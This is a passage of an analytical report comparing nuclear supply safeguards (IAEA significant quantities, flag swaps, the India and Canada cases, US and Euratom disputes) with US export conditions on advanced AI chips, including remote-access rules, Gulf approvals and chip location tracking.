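Inspectors use the IAEA's significant quantities to judge whether an error or a loss matters. The best-known figures are for plutonium and high enriched uranium, but the agency also has figures for materials that would need further enrichment or irradiation before use in a weapon. For each kind of material, it sets a timeliness goal, the period within which inspectors should be able to detect the diversion of one significant quantity. The standard values in the IAEA's safeguards glossary are as follows.

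| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| High enriched uranium, fresh | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 t | One year |
| Depleted uranium | 20 t | One year |

By this measure, the 4.34 t of enriched Australian uranium from the plant contains 195 kg of uranium-235, or 2.6 significant quantities. The 43 kg of plutonium that it helps to produce is more than five significant quantities, and Australia's 11.1 t of separated plutonium is almost 1,400.

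The timeliness goals also explain why Australia needs the IAEA. A partner's annual report could reveal a loss of natural uranium soon enough to meet the agency's goal, but it could reveal a loss of separated plutonium eleven months too late. By then, a state with everything prepared would long since have finished its weapon. Only inspectors and instruments at the plant can give a warning within weeks.

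Measurement is another weak point. The Medical Association for Prevention of War, an Australian campaign group, argued before the parliamentary committee that the margins of error at large plants could hide enough material for a bomb. If a reprocessing plant separates 8 t of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. ASNO accepted that some measurements are imprecise. The amount of plutonium in spent fuel, for example, is calculated, and nobody can confirm it precisely until a plant dissolves the fuel and recovers the plutonium.

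ASNO answered that, besides checking accounts, the IAEA uses cameras and radiation detectors to watch process lines, exits and other places where someone could remove material. If nothing has left the building, it matters less that the quantity inside is slightly uncertain. This is a good answer where the IAEA has such equipment in place. In states with nuclear weapons, though, Australia requires only that a plant handling its material be on a list of plants the IAEA *can* choose to inspect.

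### Exchanging obligations and the Nukem affair

Because the conditions attach to quantities, companies can swap the conditions on two batches of uranium without moving either batch. The industry calls this an obligation exchange, or a "flag swap". A utility might do this to have one fuel element wholly under Australian conditions instead of several that are each partly under them. Another reason, according to World Nuclear Association's *Swaps in the International Nuclear Fuel Market* (2015), is that reprocessing companies ask for fuel that carries only one set of conditions.

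Australia allows an exchange only between materials in the same category and with the same amount of uranium-235, and only if it does not reduce the quantity or quality of the material subject to Australian conditions. Exchanges within one jurisdiction are common, and the whole European Union counts as one jurisdiction because Euratom administers its nuclear accounts. Exchanges between jurisdictions are rare because they need the consent of the safeguards authorities in both jurisdictions and of the countries whose obligations are involved.

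In 1988 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* alleged that Euratom and Nukem, a German nuclear company, had used such exchanges to get around Australia's controls. They were supposedly trying mainly to avoid the rule that a buyer needs Australia's consent to enrich Australian uranium above 20%. It also alleged that Euratom was laundering South African uranium by swapping labels, and that someone had exchanged Australian material for "phantom" material that did not exist.

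John Kerin, the Australian minister responsible, replied that Euratom had met the conditions of its agreement. He said the uranium enriched above 20% was under American safeguards because of an exchange that put an equivalent quantity of other material under Australian safeguards. The policy that *Der Spiegel* cited applied to exchanges between jurisdictions, and this one had taken place entirely within Euratom. Nothing in the agreement prevented Euratom from buying South African or Namibian uranium and using it in exchanges. Nobody had substantiated the claim about phantom material.

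An Australian Senate committee later reviewed the affair in a report. Friends of the Earth Sydney had told the committee that atoms of Australian uranium "can and do get used" in the French and British weapons programmes, but the government denied this. The committee said it would need "a good deal more evidence" to conclude that equivalence was a loophole that let Australian material reach military programmes, or that Australia should abandon the practice.

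That finding is reasonable, but it concerns military use, and the Nukem case raises a narrower problem. Kerin's own account implies that a company could have uranium highly enriched without asking Australia if it first moved the Australian label to another batch. The quantity under Australian conditions stayed the same, but Australia lost its say over the enrichment, which it had wanted to control. In this case, American safeguards applied to the enriched uranium. If the exchange had been with uranium that carried no supplier's conditions, there might have been no exporter with a say, although Euratom's inspectors would still have covered the material.

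### Uranium freed for weapons

The accounts can show that a quantity of material equivalent to what Australia sold, minus what reactors have consumed, remains in peaceful use, but not where particular atoms went. Atoms from an Australian mine may have ended up in a French warhead, but they would have made no difference to the warhead, because an equal quantity of identical French uranium would have gone to a power station instead.

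A more serious worry is that imports let a country divert its own uranium to weapons. Dircks (1979), in *Declared Origin of Nuclear Materials*, a staff paper for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, concluded that exchanges of identical material posed no proliferation concern in themselves. But a buyer could put American uranium to legitimate uses and its existing stocks into explosives without breaking any promise to the United States. Dircks suggested stopping all exports to that country as one remedy.

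Suppose a country mines 500 t of uranium a year and needs 400 t for its power reactors, leaving 100 t for its weapons programme. If it imports the 400 t instead, it can use all 500 t of its own for weapons, and the exporter's accounts will still balance. This can happen in India and in the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. It cannot lawfully happen in Japan or South Korea, because IAEA safeguards also cover their domestic uranium.

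### How much India would report

Australia and India signed their supply agreement in 2014, but reporting remained in dispute. India maintained in its dealings with uranium suppliers that IAEA safeguards on its civil plants should be enough. Carlson, who had left ASNO by then, warned that India had resisted giving other suppliers detailed reports on their material. Without them, he argued, Australia would be unable to track its uranium or the plutonium made from it.

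IAEA inspections do not fully replace separate records of Australian uranium in India. India had a point that such records might seem redundant if the IAEA confirms that nothing has left its inspected civil facilities, since only those facilities may use the uranium. But the IAEA does not generally record which supplier's conditions apply to which material, and it does not enforce those conditions. An inspector could confirm that no material is missing from a plant and still be unable to tell Australia how much of the plutonium there was subject to Australian consent.

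India's fuel cycle makes the detail in these reports more important. Most Indian reactors run on natural uranium, so the yellowcake does not have to go to Europe or North America for enrichment. When Australian uranium passes through France on its way to Japan, ASNO can compare the French and Japanese reports. Uranium sent to India may never cross another border, in which case ASNO would have no second country's figures to check against India's.

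The Tribune's *Why did Australia wait over a decade to supply uranium to India* reports that nearly two years of intensive talks resolved the two governments' outstanding issues to their "mutual satisfaction" and allowed the arrangement to start operating. How much Australia can verify independently depends on what India agreed to provide. ASNO could use batch records to follow the uranium through Indian fuel plants and reactors and calculate how much plutonium it should have produced. If India provides only yearly totals, ASNO could check whether they were plausible but would have to rely on India's account of how the material was divided between plants. India already held a little Australian material before regular supply began. ASNO's tables from the end of 2020 to the end of 2023 list India only under natural uranium, so Australia had no Indian plutonium to track in those years.

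## Whether the conditions changed what buyers did

On May 18, 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that it had promised to use only for peaceful purposes. Afterward, Canada and then the United States demanded stronger promises from their other customers. Some customers gave in quickly, while others waited for the exporters to back down.

### India and the meaning of "peaceful"

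Canada gave India the reactor, later called CIRUS, as development aid. Under the agreement of April 1956, Canada paid the external costs of designing and building it, and India provided the site and local labour (NonPro Archive, *CIRUS Reactor*, 1956). The agreement limited the reactor to peaceful uses but did little to enforce the limit. *CANDU or CANDON'T* (Bratt, 1998), a history of Canadian reactor sales, quotes an official who admitted, "We knew that reactor was naked." Colleagues on the commercial side kept saying that India would otherwise get what it wanted elsewhere.

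Canada had first option on any plutonium that India did not want to keep. When told of this term, an American official replied that it meant the Canadians had no safeguards, according to a document published by the National Security Archive, a Washington group that collects declassified records. Canada did not control reprocessing either. The Arms Control Association's *The Legacy of India's Nuclear Weapons Test* recounts that India bought the design of a plutonium separation plant from an American firm in 1959 and opened the plant in 1964. India could therefore separate plutonium from the Canadian reactor's spent fuel at home.

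India maintained that a nuclear explosion could be peaceful. This was a defensible position at the time, because both superpowers were studying nuclear explosives for excavation and mining. Canada used the same idea when it urged India to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1968. Its memorandum, attached to the U.S. State Department's *NPT Canadians Continue Efforts to Enlist Indian Adherence* (1968), promised that members without nuclear weapons would get the benefits of peaceful explosions at nominal cost. The nuclear powers would have provided the explosives. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told the Canadian envoy that the treaty merely preserved the gap between nuclear haves and have-nots, and that India would not rest its security on promises, which were too often broken.

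That June, Canadian inspectors visiting CIRUS saw data suggesting that India was moving towards a nuclear device, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). In 1970 the United States, which had supplied heavy water for the reactor, told India in writing that it would not accept any explosive as a peaceful use. India disagreed. Schneider (1974) reviewed this record on the day of the test in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable to the American ambassador. Schneider concluded that the United States had a problem with the Indian government if the plutonium came from CIRUS, but found "no dissimulation" in what Indian officials had said about their nuclear policy.

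The Carnegie Endowment (2006) takes the harsher view that India "cheated on its commitments", and notes that India has since admitted testing a weapon design. The admission settles that the device was a weapon, but the 1956 promise did not define "peaceful", and the American warning came fourteen years after India accepted the heavy water under that wording. An exporter that wants a narrow meaning has to write it into the agreement, as Canada did in its later agreements.

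Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. It cancelled sales of heavy water and a turbo generator, froze C$6.7 million in loans for an Indian power reactor project and demanded early repayment of another C$8 million. It could not recover the reactor it had supplied, which ran until 2010, or the designs that India later used for its own power reactors. India lost much of the foreign technical help its civil programme had relied on, but it kept everything it needed to make more plutonium.

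### Joining the treaty to get reactors and uranium

Canada had more success with customers still awaiting delivery. In *The smiling Buddha effect*, O'Mahoney (2020) used declassified cables to study why Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty within about two years of India's test. All three had been putting off ratification, and the test had strengthened the treaty's opponents in Italy and Japan.

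South Korea wanted a Canadian power reactor. On January 6, 1975, Canada's foreign minister wrote that Canada would export it only if South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A meeting of South Korean ministers recommended accepting on January 23, and by February 26 a Canadian diplomat had learned in confidence that President Park Chung Hee had decided to ratify. A U.S. senator introduced a resolution to hold up a reactor loan on March 7, after Park's decision, although several scholars had cited that resolution in crediting American pressure for the ratification.

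South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty on April 23, 1975, because Canada required it, and so took on a duty to accept inspection. But Park continued a secret weapons programme until December 1976. O'Mahoney attributes its end to American threats and a lack of technical progress.

Italy wanted Canadian uranium and American credit for new power stations. When Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau visited Rome in March 1975, he promised only that Canada would seriously consider the uranium request once Italy had ratified the treaty. American officials hinted that Congress might cut off credits and cooperation. Italy first looked for a way to keep its supplies while staying outside the treaty, then ratified it that spring. Prime Minister Aldo Moro told his ambassador in Tokyo that Western suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned" their deliveries on ratification. He had little reason to invent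 this motive when explaining the decision to his own diplomat.

The evidence is weaker for Japan, which had been getting contradictory advice from the United States. In 1972 President Nixon told Prime Minister Eisaku Sato that Japan might take its time over ratifying the treaty to keep potential enemies worried. In 1974 the United States offered reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified. Japanese opponents of the treaty cited the offer as proof that Japan could get fuel without joining. Their argument weakened once Washington added stricter terms to those deals and told Japan plainly that it wanted ratification. Japan ratified in June 1976. Fear for its fuel supply probably helped, but Japan was also negotiating over inspections, and its main ally was now asking it to ratify.

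### Canada stops its uranium deliveries

Around the start of 1977, Canada stopped delivering uranium to the European Community and Japan until they accepted new terms. It had just tightened its export policy again. *Canada, Common Market near nuclear accord* (1977), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, describes the obstacles in Europe. Uranium could move freely between Community countries, so Canada needed one agreement covering them all. But France had nuclear weapons and rejected both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA safeguards. West Germany was under the most pressure, because it had to send its Canadian uranium to the Soviet Union for enrichment by a fixed date.

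Canada and Euratom settled in January 1978 through letters printed in *Amendment to the Agreement of 6 October 1959* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1978). Euratom agreed not to use Canadian material for any nuclear explosive or other military purpose, and accepted verification by the IAEA, with fallback safeguards. These promises last as long as the material exists.

Canada got much less on reprocessing. The main text allowed reprocessing only on conditions agreed in writing, which an annex then set out. Euratom would give Canada advance notice of the quantity, the plant and the intended use, and the two would consult, but Canada could not refuse. The annex permitted reprocessing in any plant Euratom was operating or planning, and the consultations could not interfere with either side's commercial or industrial policy. For uranium delivered before December 20, 1974, Canada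 could only request consultations under the old agreement.

France and Britain also got special treatment. France could not receive Canadian uranium for its own use until it had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but other countries could send their Canadian uranium there for enrichment or reprocessing if it left afterwards. Britain got a grace period of up to 18 months before IAEA verification had to begin.

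Japan complained about overlapping controls. When an American plant enriched Canadian uranium for a Japanese utility, both exporters' conditions applied, and the Japanese said the two sets were sometimes impossible to reconcile. *Canadian uranium exports to resume* (The Press, 1977) reports that an interim agreement between Canada and the United States in November cleared the way for shipments but did not remove all of this "double labelling". Japan seems to have accepted stricter wording than Europe. A text published by the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, probably Canada's 1978 protocol with Japan, requires the supplier's written consent for reprocessing, for enrichment above 20% and for storing the products.

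Canada lost business by holding firm. Bratt includes among the losses a possible reactor sale to Japan and a second reactor in Argentina, which went to a West German company in 1979. He argues that nonproliferation constrained Canadian sales mainly between 1974 and 1976, and that commercial interests then took priority again. Still, the suspension got Canada a written ban on explosives, including "peaceful" ones, from the whole Community.

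### The American law and Euratom

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 banned nuclear exports to any buyer that did not give the United States a right of consent over reprocessing. Euratom's 1958–1960 agreements with the United States gave it that right, but not over all American fuel. Congress offered Euratom a two-year exemption if it agreed within a month to renegotiate. On the day of the deadline, Roy Jenkins, the president of the European Commission, was reasonably sure of avoiding an embargo, according to Papers Past's *Confidence on supply of uranium*. Euratom declined, and American exports stopped.

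The standoff ended in July, when Euratom agreed to "discuss" the agreements but put off the topic of reprocessing until an international study of the fuel cycle had finished. The United States accepted this and resumed exports. The study ended in February 1980 without condemning reprocessing, and Euratom still would not negotiate.

The president could extend the exemption for one year at a time, and presidents did so until 1996, when the new agreement, which had no consent clause, took effect. For most of two decades, the United States threatened every year to stop supplying its closest allies, but neither side believed it would.

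The act required a review after three years. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) found that the law's short-term effect had been limited. The act told the president to renegotiate existing agreements on stricter terms, and officials deliberately began with the partners most likely to agree. By early 1981 they had finished with Australia, Canada, Indonesia and the IAEA, none of which caused much concern about proliferation. Agreements with 17 countries and Euratom remained unrevised, although 12 of those partners already had safeguards on all their nuclear activities and had given the United States some consent rights.

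Reluctant partners objected less to nonproliferation than to how the United States pursued it. They resented it changing agreements on its own and applying new rules to material already delivered. Countries with little oil or coal, such as Japan and Spain, thought the United States could put nonproliferation ahead of energy more easily than they could. In practice, American officials approved many of the requests they received. By February 1981, they had allowed other countries to send 2,279 spent fuel assemblies to Britain or France for reprocessing under the new standards.

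GAO could not say how many sales American companies had lost because of the act. The clearest example of a lost sale was a contract worth about $60 million to supply Argentina with a reactor vessel and components, which went to a German firm. An American company had been a leading contender, but Argentina would not accept safeguards on its whole programme. In Spain, by contrast, German suppliers had won earlier orders by offering better financing. World demand for reactors was also falling, and foreign buyers rarely distinguished the act from the Carter administration's other nuclear policies.

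The act's effect on the spread of weapons was just as hard to isolate. Since 1978, twelve more countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and no new country had acknowledged a nuclear explosion. But Pakistan appeared to be seeking a bomb, and India and South Africa still refused full safeguards. GAO would not credit or blame the act for any of this. It concluded that the controls had no apparent effect on the most worrying cases, but recommended keeping the law with selective changes because three years was too short a trial. That was fair, although the most worrying countries also had the least reason to accept American terms.

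### The exporters exempt India

After India's test, the main exporters, who became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began meeting in London to agree on common rules so that buyers could not play one off against another. France resisted requiring safeguards on a buyer's whole programme and opposed changing earlier agreements, according to a cable from the U.S. Embassy London. Canada wanted to go further than the others. In April 1977 it proposed making the guidelines binding, partly by changing "should" to "shall" throughout (NonPro Archive, *Pages 27-30 from FCO 66912*, 2023).

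The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines remained voluntary, and after 1978 the group did not meet again until 1991. In 1992 its members agreed to require safeguards on all of a non-nuclear-weapon state's nuclear activities as a condition of supply. This made it much harder for a buyer to reject Canadian or American terms and buy elsewhere.

In September 2008 the group exempted India from that requirement, as the United States had urged. India had agreed to separate its civil plants from its military ones and put the civil plants under IAEA safeguards, and it repeated its pledge not to test nuclear weapons. A 2006 American law had freed cooperation with India from some of the usual requirements. Kerr and Nikitin explain that Congress must vote to approve an agreement exempted from those requirements. President Bush signed the law approving cooperation in October 2008.

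In 2012 Australia dropped its objection to selling uranium to India, although India was still outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2015 Prime Ministers Narendra Modi and Stephen Harper announced that Canada would supply uranium too, ending what The Tribune called "40 years of acrimony and mistrust".

Supporters of the exemption could argue that isolation had failed to disarm India, and that inspecting its civil plants was better than inspecting very few. But India kept its weapons and its uninspected military plants and still gained access to the world uranium market. Any government considering a similar course could see that the penalty might eventually end, at least for a large country that important exporters wanted as a partner. Even so, India's civil nuclear programme had gone without most foreign suppliers for 34 years.

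In a different kind of enforcement, Australia has banned transfers of its nuclear material to Russia since 2014 because of Russia's actions in Ukraine. Australia must also approve transfers by its other customers, so a European utility cannot send Australian uranium to a Russian enrichment plant the way West Germany sent Canadian uranium to one in the 1970s. ASNO's accounts for the end of 2023 still list Australian depleted uranium in Russia.

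The ban also could not put much economic pressure on Russia, which has its own uranium and enrichment industry. Moloney (2014), in *Profit and Proliferation*, argues more generally that Australia has restricted its exports so much that it never dominated the market enough to influence buyers by withholding uranium. This seems right for Russia, but a refusal can still keep Australian material out of a country Australia does not trust, even if that country's behaviour stays the same.

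### What the statistical studies found

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. This suggests that even supply on peaceful terms carries a risk. But a government that already wants the option of a bomb has a reason to seek civil technology, which could explain part of the pattern.

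Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) is more encouraging. Miller combined statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 with a record of American sanctions and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that countries that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to start a weapons programme after Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s. The sanctions Washington imposed rarely stopped programmes already under way, because the governments that went ahead despite the threat had little to lose. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, in *Supply to Deny* (2020), defends nuclear assistance, arguing that the United States has used it to win nonproliferation commitments from recipients.

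O'Mahoney disputes another of Fuhrmann's findings, that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not on average make a country more likely to receive civil nuclear technology. Suppliers threatened to withhold nuclear goods from Italy, Japan and South Korea, but did not have to because all three countries ratified the treaty. A data set that records only who received technology would not show these threats. O'Mahoney also faults Miller for crediting the United States with South Korea's ratification when the documents point to Canada.

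O'Mahoney and Miller both base their arguments on threats that worked without being carried out. This is plausible, but a researcher could credit an unused threat with almost any decision not to build a bomb. The dated letters and cables from South Korea are more persuasive than a correlation because they show Park's government receiving a specific demand and then meeting it. They do not show how often such demands worked elsewhere.

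### Few suppliers and buyers with something to lose

The United States imposed its strictest terms just as it was losing its share of the reactor market. American companies supplied 86% of the reactor capacity exported to the non-communist world from 1970 to 1973, but only 39% from 1978 to 1980. The United States had also been the only source of enrichment for most foreign reactors until 1975, but Germany and France were now competing for the same customers. Iran refused to give the United States a veto over reprocessing and ordered six reactors from those two countries instead, though the revolution later stopped the work. American restrictions helped push Brazil towards the technology they were meant to keep from it. Worried about American fuel supplies and unable to buy American enrichment technology, Brazil agreed in 1975 to buy reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology,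 from Germany.

By 1980 buyers could set terms of their own. Taiwan, which had bought all six of its reactors from American companies, invited international bids for the next two. It wanted each bidder's government to commit to issuing the export licences and to guarantee enrichment for the plant's 40-year life. The US Commerce Department expected American companies to keep losing orders unless other exporters adopted the same nonproliferation rules. Industries in the strict exporting countries therefore stood to gain from common rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

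Buyers' responses also depended on how much they needed the supplier. South Korea wanted a particular reactor and had not yet received it. Israel already had a reactor that was not under international inspection, and GAO believed it could make 6 kg of plutonium a year. When the United States presented Israel with a tougher draft agreement in 1979, Israel replied that it did not wish to conclude one "at this time".

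The United States obtained its new terms most easily before trade had begun. Peru and Morocco, which had no earlier agreement to defend, accepted them soon after the act passed. To make its consent rights more acceptable, the United States gave both countries matching rights over any nuclear material they sent to it. It gave up almost nothing by doing so, since it did not expect to import any.

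## The conditions attached to exported AI chips

The terms that the United States attaches to exports of advanced AI chips are the nearest existing counterpart to a uranium supply agreement. They apply to the chips in data centres abroad and can bind the operator long after delivery. But the United States imposes most of them by regulation, which it can change without the buyer's agreement, and it has changed them repeatedly since the start of 2025.

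### What a validated end-user had to do

A validated end-user is a company that the US government has vetted so exporters can send it controlled goods without applying for a licence each time. The United States opened this status to data centres in 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published a long list of terms for these data centres in January 2025.

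Every February 1 and August 1, the operator had to report how many advanced chips of each type it had bought, transferred, installed, lost, damaged or resold at each site. This is much like the annual report that a uranium buyer's government sends to ASNO, except that the operator reported directly to a foreign government. The operator also had to keep its records for five years and cooperate with BIS audits of its records and buildings.

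Other terms dealt with theft. The server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either a roving guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. An accredited outside assessor had to certify the security every year. The operator had to keep the weights of the most advanced models on devices that no other organisation used, and to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. Any connection fast enough to extract the weights in six months or less had to be a narrow, reviewed interface, such as one that only returns answers to users' questions. At about 63 kilobytes a second, extracting a one-terabyte weights file would take six months.

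The operator could not transfer its chips to anyone based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company from the United States' favoured group of close allies could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any single country outside that group. A company from outside the group could get national validated end-user status only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and it could lose that status if either government ended the arrangement.

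### A consent rule for training that nobody enforced

These terms belonged to the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in office. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies. One of its clauses for validated end-users looks much like a uranium exporter's right of prior consent. Without permission from BIS, the operator could not train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP outside the favoured countries, or rent out its computers for such a run to a customer based outside them. The clause did not apply to models whose weights the developer published.

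The operator could change such a model a great deal without permission, because it could fine-tune the model using up to 25% of the operations used for the original training. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that allowed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of further training, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4's training.

Permission also depended on where the run took place and who the customer was, not on what the model might be able to do. A Japanese developer could have trained the same model in Japan, one of the favoured countries, without US permission. The clause would have served to keep the largest runs among allies rather than to make them safe.

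The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. BIS rescinded it in November 2026, noting that it had never been enforced. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that BIS removed most of the rule, including the legal classification for model weights. The training clause relied on that classification to define which models it covered, so it no longer covers any.

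The administration also considered a worldwide system of its own. A draft rule, withdrawn in March 2026, would reportedly have required permits for AI chip exports to every country, with terms that depended on the size of the purchase and included visits to data centres and commitments from host governments. Those government commitments would have made the system more like a uranium agreement, in which two states make promises to each other and the company operates under them.

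### From licences to a list in the Gulf

In November 2025 the United States approved chip sales to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them.

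The department has been more open about sales to China. Its conditions for licensing certain chips to Chinese buyers, published in the Federal Register (2026), include screening customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. They also cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. Outsiders cannot check whether G42 or Humain promised anything about training under the Gulf approvals, just as they cannot read the classified side letters to the Saudi nuclear agreement.

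Deliveries were slow. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in an online journal of national security law, reports that G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, but only a "first batch" of unknown size had arrived by July 2026. American officials worried about G42's reported ties to the Chinese company Huawei and about the Emirates' wider relationship with China. The Commerce Department also reportedly pressed the Emirates to fulfil its investment pledges before the department authorised sales.

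In July 2026 the United States dropped the licence requirement for buyers on an approved list. The rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on July 10. The list has three parts:

- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces but not state-owned companies
- G42 and a related company, Core42
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI

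An exporter can ship without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Other companies can apply to join it, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's summary, gives the date as April 10, but the official text gives April 6 in both places where the deadline appears. According to the introduction to the rule, the two companies must reapply to keep their status if they have not become American companies by then. Under the binding note on the list, the approval ends on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The note does not mention becoming American, so BIS appears free to extend the approval whether or not the companies do so.

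Just Security objects that the Emirates seems to have made no new security commitments in return, and that the United States lost the conditions in its earlier licences, including limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres. It also expects model weights to be harder to protect from theft, because American officials now have less legal authority and see less of what happens in the Gulf. American ownership of G42 would restore some of that oversight, but the chips can arrive before that ownership is in place.

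### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could still rent them in a third country. American export controls did not cover rentals from overseas data centres because BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

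The November 2026 rule narrowed this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in embargoed countries or Macau. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, and decides everything else case by case.

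BIS sets the threshold at 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". For each chip, this is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, the threshold is

12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17.

The threshold is a tenth of the full speed of the cluster that trained GPT-4. Because the rule restricts the rate of computation and not the total, a data centre just below the threshold could still complete a run of GPT-4's size for a Chinese customer in about eleven months at full speed, though it would take longer in practice. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that work as a linked whole, but a customer might still rent from several unconnected ones.

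The rule also applies after delivery. If an operator buys chips for permitted customers and later wants to rent them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a licence for the change, even if it acquired the chips second-hand. This requirement is the closest current match to a uranium exporter's prior consent, because the exporting state can refuse a specified later use of goods that have already left its territory.

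The rule also caused a dispute over earlier arrangements. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about those arrangements "contestable". In the late 1970s, America's nuclear partners likewise resented new conditions on material they had already received.

BIS also put some pressure on host countries. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there, although American companies are exempt if the required reports are filed. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Companies on the UAE list must still follow the new rule on remote access, because the list leaves all end-use restrictions in force. The November rule therefore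 restored part of the protection that Just Security had complained of losing in July.

### Chips that go missing

Licence conditions do nothing about chips that a buyer has secretly sent elsewhere. At a hearing on December 3, 2026, senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling to China. He conceded that smugglers were moving computers that contain Nvidia chips, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His admission confirms that smuggling happens, but not how many chips are involved, which is hard to estimate because the participants hide the trade.

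The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It is not yet law. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach it and two related bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach them. Congress must still pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century. One of the related bills would give Congress 30 days to block licences for some advanced chips, much as American nuclear law makes the government wait before a reprocessing approval takes effect.

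Under the Chip Security Act as drafted, the checks could take the form of inspections, statements by the companies or signals from the chips themselves. A signal can show roughly where a chip is because it cannot travel faster than light. A server at a known place sends a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km in a millisecond, so

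maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2.

A reply within one millisecond puts the chip no more than 100 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass for one next to a server in Kuala Lumpur unless someone has extracted its signing key. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell which of two neighbouring data centres has the chip.

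The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not answer a request for confirmation.

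Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On November 30 the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes the aim as helping "to combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". Nvidia gave no start date. The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for customers who cooperate. But a smuggler could disconnect the chips, so an inspector would still have to investigate whenever the signals stop.

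China denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). For oversight of training, though, the main limitation of location checks is that a chip can be where it should be while its user trains any model.

### What an approved user may train

Most of these conditions are meant to keep chips, computing power or weights away from rivals of the United States, above all China. They deal much less with what an approved user trains.

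| Terms | Main aim | Limits on an approved user's training |
|---|---|---|
| Validated end-user terms, January 2025 | Prevent diversion of chips and theft of weights | Permission for the largest runs outside favoured countries or for customers based outside them; never enforced |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Security and reporting | Unknown, because the terms are unpublished |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | Make it easier to supply trusted buyers | None based on a model's size or capability |
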